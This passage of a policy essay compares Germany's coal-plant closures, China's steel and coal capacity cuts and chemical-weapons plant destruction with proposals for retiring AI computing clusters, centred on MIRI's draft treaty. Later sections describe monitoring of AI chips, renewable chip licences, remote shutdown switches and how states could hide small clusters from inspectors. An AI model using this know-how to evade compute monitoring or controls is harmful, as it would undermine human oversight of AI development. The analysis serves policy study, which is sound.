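Germany's coal exit law, which took effect in August 2020, requires coal-fired power generation to end by 2038 at the latest. The hazard in this case was carbon dioxide, which the law treats as a reason to close every plant eventually, whatever its safety record. Germany used reverse auctions to close plants burning hard coal and small plants burning lignite, a softer, dirtier coal.

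Owners bid a price per megawatt of capacity. If the offers exceeded the capacity the government wanted to close, the Federal Network Agency, which regulates the electricity market, chose the bids with the lowest cost relative to the emissions avoided. Each winner received the price it had bid, up to a legal maximum.

In Germany's first auction to close coal plants, in September 2020, the Federal Network Agency sought 4,000 megawatts of closures and could pay up to €165,000 per megawatt. It accepted eleven bids totaling 4,788 megawatts, because the last winning plant pushed the total past the target. The winners asked for about €6,000 to €150,000 per megawatt, with an average of about €66,000, and the total cost was about €317 million. Paying all of them the maximum would have cost €790 million.

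One of the winners was Vattenfall's plant at Hamburg-Moorburg, which had cost about €3 billion to build and had been running for only about five years. Even at the highest winning price, its 1,600 megawatts would have earned no more than €240 million. Vattenfall had already brought a separate arbitration over the plant's permits, claiming US$1.4 billion, according to UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v Germany I*.

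An owner accepts so little if the plant is losing money and the next offer is likely to be worse. The law cut the maximum price in steps to €89,000 per megawatt, so an 800-megawatt plant could receive at most €132 million in the first round and €71 million in the last. After the auctions, the agency would order the remaining plants to close, generally the oldest first, and pay their owners nothing. It could also order closures without payment if a later round attracted too few bids.

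Because the maximum payment fell over time, owners had reason to come forward early, and those who waited risked being closed without payment at the end. The threat of unpaid closure was credible partly because the court had already ruled in the nuclear case that a closure is not necessarily an expropriation.

The auction attracted the plants their owners valued least. Some would probably have closed soon anyway as the price of emission permits rose, so part of the money was probably wasted. The agency reduced this problem by comparing bids by the plants' emissions, which it could calculate from the fuel each plant had burned.

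An auction for AI clusters would have the same weakness, but more severely. Chips lose value much faster than power stations, so owners would offer their oldest machines, which are the least useful for training a dangerous model. The state could count the chips it bought out, but it has no measure comparable to emissions for ranking clusters by danger. The largest clusters also belong to a few companies, and an auction with three or four bidders who know each other's position is easy to manipulate.

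### A negotiated price for lignite

Two companies, RWE in the Rhineland and LEAG in the east, owned nearly all of Germany's large lignite plants and the mines that fed them, so there was no real competition that the government could use to lower compensation. It negotiated instead and agreed to pay €2.6 billion to RWE and €1.75 billion to LEAG in exchange for fixed closing dates.

The European Commission has to examine payments like these because a government could use them to favour a company over its rivals. It approved the auctions in November 2020, before the first winners were announced, because competition between bidders gave some assurance that the state was not overpaying. The lignite payments were negotiated, which gave no such assurance, and in March 2021 the Commission opened a full investigation into them.

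The European Commission was unsure whether the government had calculated the companies' lost profits correctly, since nobody could know how much a lignite plant would have earned in the 2030s. It did not approve RWE's payment until December 2023. For LEAG, the Commission and the German government agreed in principle in June 2024 that about €1.2 billion would cover fixed costs, such as restoring the mines and supporting workers. The remaining €550 million or so would depend on whether the plants would have been profitable.

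That last condition is useful for assets whose future value is uncertain. An AI company ordered to close a cluster would probably predict large profits, so a government could pay the provable costs at once and the rest only if similar clusters elsewhere made money.

### Coal plants that came back

Germany kept some closed plants in working order. If a grid operator thought the network might fail without a plant, it left the electricity market but stayed in reserve, ready to run when called on. Electricity customers paid for its upkeep through their network charges. Separately, starting in 2016, Germany paid the owners of eight large lignite units to keep them on standby for four years each, able to start within about ten days, before closing them for good.

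In 2022 Russia cut its gas deliveries to Europe. In July the German parliament passed an emergency law that let reserve plants sell electricity again, so that power stations would burn less gas. The hard-coal plant at Mehrum returned at the beginning of August. Heyden followed at the end of the month, although its owner, Uniper, had won a payment in the first auction to stop using it. Five of the lignite units, with a combined capacity of about 1,900 megawatts, came back in October. Most of these plants left the market again when the emergency rules expired at the end of March 2024.

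The reactors that closed in 2011 were not available in the same way, because they had lost their right to operate and their owners had moved on to dismantling them. The government could only keep the last three reactors running a little longer, until 15 April 2023. The Moorburg coal plant was not restarted either.

For electricity, the reserve worked as the government intended. It restored in weeks capacity that would have taken years to build, though running the plants caused some months of extra pollution. This added only a small amount to emissions that accumulate over decades, and the plants stopped again on schedule. Still, people who had supported the coal exit mainly for the climate could fairly complain that the state had paid for closures and then suspended them.

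### Reserve or scrapping

Germany's experience supports keeping a retired asset in reserve when its hazard builds up slowly and the state may need it in a crisis. Reserve status also makes sense when the finding of hazard may be wrong or the owner could fix the fault. This can apply to a suspended AI model, whose weights cost almost nothing to store.

AI clusters are harder to hold in reserve than lignite plants. A lignite unit is still useful after four years idle, but AI chips lose most of their value in that time. An owner whose chips are held in reserve would therefore lose nearly as much as one whose chips are scrapped, and would also have to pay for the building. The reserve period for chips would have to be short, or the state would have to pay for it.

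The more serious problem is that a closed cluster could be restarted. A coal plant does harm only while it burns coal, but a large cluster restarted for three months might finish training a dangerous model, which would still exist after the cluster closed again. The pressure to restart it would be strongest in a war or a technological race, when officials would be least inclined to be careful. Germany needed a new law to bring its coal plants back, and parliament passed one within weeks.

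Scrapping the hardware is safer than keeping it in reserve if even a brief return to use would do lasting harm. A government that still prefers a reserve could make a restart slow and visible by having an independent custodian remove the fast cables and switches that training depends on and store them elsewhere. Like the lignite plants with their ten-day start-up time, the machines would remain usable but could not be restarted overnight.

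## China's cuts to steel and coal capacity

China closed steelworks and coal mines mainly because it had too many of them, whereas Germany closed power stations because of their emissions or the risk of an accident. In February 2016 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced plans to cut annual capacity by 100 to 150 million tonnes for steel and 500 million tonnes for coal. Officials reported that they had met both targets two years early, yet in 2025 and 2026 the government was again trying to hold steel capacity down. Much of the steel capacity it removed had already been idle, and its rules let companies build new furnaces in exchange for old ones.

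### Targets and named furnaces

China's steel mills could make about 1.2 billion tonnes a year when the programme began, but they had made only 803.8 million in 2015, according to the Economic Times. Steel prices were at their lowest in years, and many mills were deep in debt.

China could meet its steel targets without cutting output. The industry ministry wanted mills to use 80% of their capacity by 2020, up from 70%, according to SteelOrbis' *China to raise steel capacity usage rate to 80 percent by 2020*. If the government removed 150 million tonnes of capacity, 80% of the rest would be 840 million tonnes a year, more than China made in 2015.

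The State Council planned to close 500 million tonnes of coal capacity within three to five years and consolidate another 500 million into fewer, more efficient companies, according to Xinhua's *China stops approving new coal mines* (2016). Officials expected about 300 million tonnes of the consolidated capacity to close as well, for a total of 800 million.

The NDRC, the state planning body, divided the steel cuts among 30 provinces and all the large state-owned steel companies, as Kallanish's *China NDRC confirms capacity reduction target* (2016) reported. At a briefing by China's State Council (2016) that August, officials said that each province had signed a letter of responsibility and that the steel assignments specified particular companies and equipment. The government exempted the most advanced plants, forced out the most backward, and used incentives to retire a share of those in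 between.

China's target for 2016 was to cut 45 million tonnes of steel capacity and 250 million tonnes of coal capacity. The steel letters were not ready until June, and by the end of July the provinces had made 47% of the steel cuts and 38% of the coal cuts. Lian Weiliang, a deputy director of the NDRC, said many companies had left their closures until the last quarter, and some until December.

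### Money for workers

The central government created a fund of 100 billion yuan, then about $15 billion, for workers who would lose their jobs. The money was mainly for employees of state-owned companies, although local governments could also use it for eligible workers at private ones. Guizhou province's rules let companies spend it on severance, unpaid wages, and living allowances and insurance contributions for workers who retired early.

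The fund did not pay owners for their furnaces or mines, but it helped them indirectly, because a company that used public money to pay overdue wages had less debt. Owners could also make money from a closed steel furnace by selling the right to build a replacement.

The finance ministry had distributed 27.6 billion yuan by late May 2016, according to Xinhua (2016). It divided this first payment among provinces by how much capacity each had to close, how many workers it had to resettle and how difficult the job would be. Provinces that exceeded their targets would get a bonus. Lian said the government was holding back about 20% until inspectors had approved the closures, and that a province that missed its deadlines would lose money and have to answer for the failure.

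This design rewarded speed, as Germany's falling price ceiling for coal plants did, but it also rewarded tonnage closed. A province got the same credit towards its target for closing a mill that had been idle for months as for closing a busy one, and closing the idle mill was far easier.

A journalist at the August briefing asked why the government did not leave closures to the market. Lian replied that companies with workers to resettle and debts to repay might never close on their own. That is a fair argument for paying the workers, but it does not explain why the state had to set each province's capacity cuts.

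### What counted as closed

Ten inspection teams visited the steel and coal provinces in late August and September 2016, after each province had inspected itself. They had to confirm on site that steel companies had dismantled their equipment, mining companies had sealed their shafts, and the closures could not be reversed. They also checked whether the subsidy had reached the workers and whether local governments had published details of the closures.

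Steel plants and coal mines are easy to see. SteelOrbis' *Shandong Province achieves capacity reduction targets for 2016* (2016) lists that province's cuts furnace by furnace, beginning with a 1,750-cubic-metre blast furnace at Jinan, which is too large to move overnight.

The checks were weak because the inspectors were not independent. Qi (2017) reported on two small state-owned mines in Xinjiang that closed ahead of schedule. Inspectors confirmed that the mines could not reopen, that the workers had been resettled and that the subsidy money was in order, but they worked for the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, the regional body that had promised the closures. National officials then approved the Corps' work for the year as a whole.

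Local officials had good reasons to exaggerate their cuts, because mills supplied jobs and taxes while Beijing judged officials partly on how much capacity they closed. Feng's *Efforts to cut steel capacity not working* describes the NDRC's concern in August 2016 after provinces and state companies reported 13 million tonnes of steel capacity cuts in one month. A Greenpeace campaigner accused local governments of protecting "zombie" mills, which produce nothing but have never formally shut down.

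The central government was still ordering checks on closed coal mines years after the closures began. The NDRC's *2019年煤炭化解过剩产能工作要点*, its 2019 plan for cutting excess coal capacity, ordered new checks on mines closed since 2016 and required provinces to correct the faults that auditors had found. The following year's plan extended the checks to every mine closed under the programme. These orders show that the government did not trust the first approvals of the closures, but they do not state how many mines had reopened.

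### Illegal induction furnaces

In 2017 the government also campaigned against induction furnaces, which melt scrap metal with an electric current. They are small and cheap, but they do little to remove impurities, so their steel can be dangerously weak. In *Chinese steelmaking capacity reduced in 2016, not increased*, Bai and Butterworth of the metals consultancy CRU wrote that these furnaces had been undermining the steel market. They took the political priority given to the campaign as a sign that Beijing was serious.

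Induction furnaces are much easier to hide than blast furnaces, and their owners had no reason to report illegal production. Closing them could therefore raise official output, because their customers would turn to registered mills. Any comparison of capacity cuts with production figures has to allow for this shift, which nobody can measure precisely.

Induction furnaces also have legal uses, such as melting alloys in stainless-steel mills, which complicates a ban. The ministry's 2026 rules on replacing steel capacity cap these furnaces at half the size of a mill's main furnaces, to keep mills from using alloys as an excuse to make ordinary steel. AI chips present a similar problem, but a ban on training dangerous models would be harder to enforce with size limits, because the same chips do both permitted and forbidden work.

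### Idle plants in the totals

The State Council said China had removed 65 million tonnes of steel capacity in 2016, well above the target. Most of that capacity was not operating, according to two outside estimates, which differ on what this means.

| Estimate for 2016 | Removed | Already idle | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenpeace and Custeel | 85 million tonnes | 62 million (73%) | Operating capacity rose by 36.5 million |
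| CRU | 67 million tonnes | 44 million (66%) | Total capacity fell by about 60 million |

Greenpeace commissioned its estimate from Custeel, a Chinese steel consultancy. According to Greenpeace's *Despite claims of cuts, China sees steel operating capacity increase in 2016* (2017), companies restarted 54 million tonnes of idle capacity in 2016 and opened 12 million tonnes of new plant. Feng reported that 14 of the 24 areas with steel targets had cut only idle capacity.

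The figure of 36.5 million tonnes is doubtful because restarts and new plants added 66 million tonnes of operating capacity and closures removed 23 million, a net increase of 43 million. Custeel also raised concerns about the definitions and calculations soon after publication, and Greenpeace added a notice promising to correct any errors. The estimate of the idle share is more reliable, since CRU reached a similar estimate while disputing Greenpeace's conclusion.

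Bai and Butterworth objected that a mill still counts as capacity if it closes and later reopens. They estimated that companies had shut 60 million tonnes of capacity in late 2015 because of losses. Reopening those mills in 2016 changed where steel was made but not how much China could make. Xu Zhaoyuan, a government researcher quoted by Feng, also said that any plant that could reopen should count as effective capacity.

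Both definitions are useful, for different purposes. Idle mills restarted in 2016 when prices rose, so scrapping them helps prevent a future glut. But scrapping an idle mill does not reduce current smog, which was another reason for wanting less steel. Steel output grew by 1.2% in 2016 to 808.37 million tonnes, according to China Economic Review's *Greenpeace*.

Earlier drives had done no better at reducing production. Chen Qingtai, who used to run a State Council research centre, counted five attempts to cut steel capacity between 2003 and 2014, while output rose 2.7 times. The government ordered direct cuts in steel output in 2021 and 2022, which also suggests that closing plants was not enough.

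### When coal became expensive

The coal programme limited how much the remaining mines could produce. The State Council's policy, summarised in the IEA's *Opinions of the State Council on Resolving Overcapacity in the Coal Industry*, recalculated each mine's capacity on the basis of 276 working days a year instead of the usual 330. This cut permitted production by about a sixth without closing any mines.

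Prices recovered quickly. Lian credited the capacity cuts, because coal consumption had fallen by 4% and steel consumption by 1.9% in the first seven months of 2016. This is plausible for coal, since the limit on working days immediately reduced production at operating mines. It is less convincing for steel, because removing a mill that was not selling anything does not reduce supply.

Higher prices then made owners less willing to close. In November 2016 the Development Research Center of the State Council (2016) listed rising steel and coal prices among the programme's difficulties. The government relaxed the limit on working days that autumn. A limit on use works quickly and is easy to lift, which makes it a good emergency measure but a weak form of retirement.

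Coal policy gradually shifted towards securing supply. The NDRC told provinces in its coal plan for 2018, *2018年煤炭化解过剩产能工作要点*, to develop better mines before closing worse ones and to keep prices broadly stable. By the end of 2018 the government had counted 810 million tonnes of coal capacity and more than 150 million tonnes of steel capacity as closed, according to the NDRC's *关于做好2019年重点领域化解过剩产能工作的通知* (2019).

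Some later coal closures resemble the retirement of hazardous AI systems because they were based on danger. The 2019 plan required safety assessments of mines more than a kilometre deep that were prone to gas outbursts or sudden rock failures. Mines where existing methods could not control the danger went onto that year's closure list.

### New furnaces for old

Throughout these cuts, a company could still build a furnace if it retired enough old capacity, either its own or another company's. The first version of this rule, in 2014, required companies to retire 1.25 tonnes of old capacity for each new tonne in heavily polluted regions and one tonne elsewhere, according to Caixin's *China's New Steel Rules Test Limits of Industrial Decarbonization* (2026). Revisions in 2017 and 2021 favoured electric arc furnaces, which pollute less than the usual blast-furnace route.

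A replacement ratio above one guarantees that total capacity falls on paper, but operating capacity can still rise. If a company retires 1.25 million tonnes of capacity to build 1 million, operating capacity rises when more than a fifth of the old capacity was idle. At a ratio of 1.5, the threshold is a third.

The rule also made old furnaces valuable, because the owner of an otherwise worthless mill could sell its capacity to a company that wanted to build. Part of the compensation therefore came from the rest of the industry, and owners had a reason to keep a failing mill on the books until a buyer appeared. The 2017 revision at least prevented double payment by barring companies from exchanging capacity that counted towards the government's targets or had received money from the workers' fund. It also excluded induction furnaces, and the 2021 rules excluded the capacity of zombie companies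 that nobody had restructured or liquidated.

The ministry suspended all exchanges of old capacity for new in August 2024 and issued new rules on 18 May 2026. The rules raise the ratio nationwide to 1.5 tonnes retired for each tonne built, or 1.25 after a genuine merger. At the 1.5 ratio, the owner of a new 1,280-cubic-metre blast furnace, which counts as 1.18 million tonnes a year, would have to retire 1.77 million tonnes. That would mean closing three 600-cubic-metre furnaces, which count as 0.7 million tonnes each. Some electric furnaces and low-carbon methods still qualify for one-for-one exchanges.

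Caixin's *China Tightens Steel Capacity Swap Rules as Profits Shrink* (2026) describes the aim as closing loopholes that let capacity persist or even expand. The main changes are:

- A company cannot exchange capacity if its furnaces have run below 25% of capacity, or for fewer than 90 days a year, for two years in a row.
- Companies must dismantle the old equipment before the new furnace starts work, under the supervision of provincial officials or the state-owned group that owns it.
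- A plan expires if construction has not begun within 24 months.
- From May 2028, a company can use another company's capacity only by merging with it.

The test for idle capacity appears to apply to a company's furnaces as a whole, so a busy steelmaker could still retire a furnace that had not run for years and count its capacity in full.

### Overcapacity again

Surplus steel capacity remained after the programme meant to remove it had ended. A draft steel industry policy for the five years from 2021 listed pressure from overcapacity among the remaining problems. OECD's *Steel market and industry prospects* estimates that world steel demand fell by 2.6% in 2025, the fourth annual fall in a row, and expects the long decline in Chinese demand to continue.

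In September 2025 five ministries published a plan for 2025 and 2026 that prohibited new steel capacity and called for further cuts in output. S&P's Chinese credit-rating business expected these cuts to be gradual and milder than those that began in 2016. Coal policy moved in the opposite direction. The industry's plan to 2030 prioritizes secure supply, although it also projects that consumption will peak by then.

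### What a cluster programme would have to count

A government that wanted to reduce AI computing could easily repeat China's mistake with idle mills. If it set a target for the number of chips to retire, owners would offer the ones they were not using, and dangerous projects would continue. It would need to know how much computing each cluster could do and how much it had done over the past year or two. Electricity meters and the operator's job records could supply the second figure.

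An idle cluster would still matter because its owner could use it to train a model next month. The state should close it if the hazard justifies that, but should not count the closure as a cut in current activity. Any test of use would also tempt owners to run pointless calculations to pass it. China's 90-day threshold has the same weakness, though running a blast furnace just to pass costs far more than running chips.

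Replacement is a bigger problem for chips than for steel because each generation of chips does more work for the same electricity. If new chips do twice as much computing per watt, and an owner must retire 1.5 megawatts of old machines for each new megawatt, electricity use falls by a third but computing capacity rises by a third. Officials applying a replacement rule to AI would have to measure computing capacity directly and update their ratings whenever a new chip appeared.

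The state could avoid trading old capacity for new by refusing permission for new clusters while it closed old ones. Construction is easy to see, and a developer who has not yet bought the chips has much less to lose than the owner of an existing cluster. China announced a ban on new steel projects in 2016 but exempted replacement projects, and it has been tightening the terms for them ever since.

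## Destruction under inspection: chemical weapons plants and draft treaties on AI chips

The inspectors who approved two coal-mine closures in Xinjiang worked for the body that had promised to close the mines. Governments that distrust each other need outside inspectors, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has supplied them since 1997. Its members have destroyed or converted every chemical weapons plant they declared. A November 2025 draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) borrows from the Convention and would put most of the world's AI chips under international monitoring. The United States and China would have to lead any such agreement, and so far they have agreed only to hold talks.

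### How the Convention closes a plant

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not make, keep or use chemical weapons, and they must eliminate the plants that made them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks each step.

1. **Declaration.** Within 30 days of joining, a state lists every plant it has used to make chemical weapons since 1946.
2. **Closure.** Within 90 days the state disables the plant. Inspectors confirm this, then fit seals and monitoring instruments.
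3. **Plan.** At least 180 days before destruction begins, the state submits a detailed plan, and the OPCW agrees with it how inspectors will check the work.
4. **Destruction.** Inspectors visit during the work and certify the result.

A state can also ask to convert a plant to peaceful use. The converted plant must be no easier to turn into a weapons plant than any other factory, and inspectors can enter it at any time for ten years. The state normally pays for the destruction and the inspections.

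Members destroy the weapons themselves on a timetable that stops one rival from disarming much faster than another. *Order of destruction*, the part of the treaty's annex that sets the timetable, requires equal annual cuts in the less dangerous categories. Members must destroy 1% of the most dangerous category by the third year, 20% by the fifth, 45% by the seventh and all of it by the tenth.

According to NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention, fourteen states declared 97 production plants, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23. Seven of the converted plants remain under OPCW monitoring. NACWC also reports that eight states destroyed 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, all but 1,811 tonnes from the most dangerous category.

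Closing the plants went much faster than destroying the weapons. By 2013 members had disabled every plant on the list, but Russia and the United States had already missed the treaty's final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their stockpiles. Russia then planned to finish in December 2015 but took until September 2017. The United States destroyed its last munitions at Blue Grass, Kentucky, on 7 July 2023, as Chemistry World reported. That was two months ahead of its revised schedule and 11 years after the treaty deadline.

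The American programme cost tens of billions of dollars. Destroying nerve agents safely is slow and expensive, and other members preferred late destruction to a quarrel that might have stopped it. AI chips should be much easier to destroy, since an industrial shredder can destroy one in seconds, so a state that took 11 extra years to scrap its chips could not plausibly blame technical difficulty.

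### The plants nobody declared

OPCW inspectors start from the list each state provides, which has been the system's main weakness. Syria joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus. According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, inspectors visited 21 of its 23 declared sites. They considered the other two too dangerous to visit, but the Syrians had already moved the equipment from those two to sites the inspectors could reach. The OPCW was satisfied that it had seen all the declared production equipment destroyed. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people at Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible.

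Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stockpile in September 2017. Six months later, someone used a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union to poison a former spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies responsibility.

To deal with undeclared sites, the Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. No member used this power in the treaty's first quarter-century. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned of the site, and it will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

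### MIRI's draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting the development of AI powerful enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They expect the halt to last until such systems can be made safe, potentially decades. Three of the paper's four authors, including Barnett, also worked on the study that rated the readiness of shutdown tools.

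MIRI has published the proposal in several forms. An earlier text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, relied on a strong central authority. The November 2025 version has the United States and China do most of the checking, since their intelligence agencies already watch each other. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, condensed more than fifty pages for general readers. In July a conference published a 16-page version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), under the same title.

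Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China, and each could veto any decision. Beneath it, the Coalition Technical Body would keep registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits.

Nobody can tell before training how dangerous a model will be, so the draft limits the number of calculations instead:

- Above 10²⁴ calculations, training is banned. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times as many. The FRONTIER Act in the US Congress would apply only to models a hundred times above the draft's limit.
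- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must hand over its code and data in advance and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both give written consent, and the Technical Body can pause the run.
- Below 10²², anyone can train without permission.
- Developers cannot spend more than 10²³ calculations on further training of a model that existed before the agreement.

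The draft would not retire any existing model. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models already above the main limit in mid-2025. They considered it infeasible to stop people from using these models, because many have open weights. They also judged that the models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence.

That judgement is now dated, as it came before Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face breach. The authors say that governments would need to control running models, as well as training them, once a trained model could cause catastrophic harm. Whether either case amounts to catastrophic harm is debatable, but in July 2026 the authors still described the proposal as technically sufficient "if implemented today".

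### Registering and moving the chips

The draft covers any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have a fast enough connection, or work on the same job. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would qualify.

Each government would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them to declared sites and register them. The register would record the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips and how they are connected, and would be updated every 90 days. An inspection team should be able to reach any site from an international airport within 12 hours.

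Most large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners, once inspectors had fitted monitoring equipment. Owners of small clusters might have to send their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could buy chips outright or offer cheap electricity to owners who came forward early.

The authors' own estimates show why small clusters are the hard part:

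| Cluster size (H100 equivalents) | Time to reach 10²² calculations | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations | When authorities would have registered them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The draft would give a government 120 days to register its clusters, but the last column shows that the authors expect some to take until the second year. They suggest starting with the largest sites instead. This would cover most of the computing power quickly but give a dishonest state more time to hide the rest.

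The fate of a chip outside a monitored site would depend on its circumstances:

- A person could keep a small number of chips, at or below the threshold, but could not connect them into a larger cluster or rotate them among sites to avoid monitoring.
- Governments would have to search for undeclared clusters, using sales records, electricity data, interviews and undercover operations against smugglers.
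- A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, and nobody could sell its parts without permission. The government could buy broken chips cheaply to keep repairers from reviving them.
- Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and factories that they could not monitor would stop making AI chips.

The rule about broken chips is stricter than the American telecoms programme because inspectors would have to be present at the destruction, whereas the telecoms programme let carriers certify it themselves.

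### Checking what a cluster is doing

Inspectors have to know what the chips are running as well as how many there are. Under the draft, tamper-proof cameras and people on site would watch the hardware, instruments would record its power use, heat and network traffic, and the operator would declare each job. Inspectors could then rerun a sample of the declared jobs to see whether the results matched.

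If the inspectors could not be confident about a cluster, its owner would have to switch it off, and someone would have to keep checking that it stayed off. This is the draft's closest equivalent to a retirement order, and it could apply even without evidence that the owner had misused the cluster.

An idle cluster is easier to check than one in permitted use. The power meter should read almost nothing, the seals should be intact, and the serial numbers should match both the register and the manufacturer's sales records. The owner would have to give inspectors 14 days' notice before moving the chips, and inspectors could follow them to the new site.

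Arms inspectors have done work comparable to monitoring AI data centres. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors monitor certain former missile factories for 13 years. They could weigh vehicles that left and sometimes X-ray them, but could not enter the factories. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to watch nuclear sites. Its inspectors look for particular materials, whereas a data centre gives off much the same heat whether it is training a permitted or a forbidden model.

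### States that stay outside

Governments in the agreement would by default refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to a country that stayed out. People in that country could still rent monitored chips through the cloud, but the draft raises the possibility of removing that access too. The main benefit of joining is therefore the right to own large clusters.

If a state or company appeared to be building superintelligence anyway, members would normally start with sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, identify its targets and stop once the danger had passed. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

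Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. They argue that open threats deter better than unspoken ones and that written conditions would limit abuse. The conditions would be hard to enforce against the two leading members, the United States and China. The Executive Council would review each action but could condemn one only by consensus, so either country could block a finding against its own strike. A country that never joined would also have no reason to accept that the agreement made an attack on its territory lawful.

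A member wishing to leave would give 12 months' notice and, before departing, would have to send its covered clusters and chip-making equipment to sites under the Council's control or make them permanently unusable. This is the only point at which the draft requires members to scrap or surrender working hardware as a matter of course, and the government would have to comply just as it had decided to stop cooperating. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, as the paper acknowledges.

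### Locks and licences instead of scrapping

Scrapping every large cluster would make cheating much slower. One paper estimates that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild both the chips and the industry that makes them. The paper still favors monitoring, because scrapping would end useful services along with the dangerous training.

A monitored cluster resembles a chemical weapons plant converted to peaceful use. Inspectors could replace the fast cables that training depends on with slow ones and check them on each visit. The state would have retired the cluster's ability to train a large model, but the owner could still serve existing ones.

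Chips could also help with the checking, for example by letting a server estimate their location. The server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside and sends it back. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 2,000 kilometres and the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the key.

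A location check can reveal that someone has moved a chip, but it does not stop the chip working. With a renewable licence, the chip would run only for a fixed period or number of calculations, then stop until it received a new signed permission. A government could shut down a cluster by declining to renew its licence, and smuggled chips would soon stop working. If the government had made a mistake, it could restore the cluster by issuing another licence.

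None of this is ready for use between hostile states. According to a 2024 Center for a New American Security report cited by Scher and colleagues, secure versions would take two to five years to develop, though weaker ones might take months. Chip makers would then need time to produce or modify enough chips. Today's chips lack the necessary tracking software, owners can refuse updates, and a capable government could probably break the protections. Scher and colleagues reported no significant progress since 2024, so they would begin with on-site inspectors.

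Stronger versions have been suggested that could hold the two powers to an agreement. Each power could install switches in the other's data centres that would shut down the chips permanently. A licence could require signatures from several governments, or the clusters could sit in third countries that would confiscate them if a member left the agreement.

Those arrangements would make leaving the treaty much harder. But a country that gave a rival such a switch would also let that rival disrupt its hospitals and banks if they used the same chips. Hackers would try to steal the signing keys. A licence that expires is safer than a permanent switch because the victim of a mistake or an attack can recover, and governments could keep a reserve of licences for essential services.

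### Other drafts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which predates MIRI's draft, proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and took some of its principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, by the research organisation Forethought, has the opposite aim. It proposes that allied countries build advanced AI together. The members would include the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with countries essential to making chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly ran communications satellites.

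A joint project would need large clusters, so it would concentrate computing power instead of retiring it. It might be easier to negotiate because members would share the benefits, but China would be unlikely to stop its own work for a project that American allies controlled. Scher and colleagues reject joint development, arguing that nobody, including an international body, yet knows how to build such a system safely.

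### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that someone will hide a cluster. The paper estimates that smugglers may already have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. It suggests that intelligence agencies could find clusters of 10,000 chips, might or might not find clusters of 1,000, and would probably struggle to find clusters of fewer than 100. A thousand H100s could reach the banned level of training in 12 days. They draw about 0.7 megawatts before cooling, which a factory could easily conceal.

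The proposal's answer is that no single method has to succeed. Sales records, electricity use and spies would each catch some offenders, and people who reported hidden clusters could get asylum abroad. Members could also demand challenge inspections, with access to the site within 24 hours. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a large majority to stop such an inspection, whereas this draft requires both Council members to approve it. China and the United States could therefore each veto inspections on their own territory, so the inspections would work best in other countries.

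The hidden cluster would be less dangerous than the 12-day figure suggests, because a thousand H100s would need more than three years to reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. The greater worry is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years 10²⁴ calculations would achieve what takes about 8 × 10²⁵ today, and eventually home computers would be enough to train such models.

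The draft treaty would ban the research that produces these savings, along with research into better AI chips. The Technical Body would decide which work to ban and which to supervise, and medical or industrial projects could continue if they did not advance general AI abilities. Officials would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. According to the paper, the leading AI companies employ an estimated 5,000 researchers, and it would be feasible to watch a significant share of them.

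They call restricting research "normally a bad idea", and it is the least convincing part of the plan because, as they admit, a few people using ordinary computers can develop a new method. Without the research restrictions, however, the limits on training would soon stop working, and officials would have to keep lowering the 16-chip threshold until it applied to ordinary consumers.

A third difficulty is that AI chips have many legitimate uses, some of them secret. The draft would let military and intelligence sites use more automatic monitoring and admit fewer foreign inspectors. The proposal acknowledges that other countries might consider this unfair. The exception would also weaken checks at the places where a government would be most likely to put a forbidden project.

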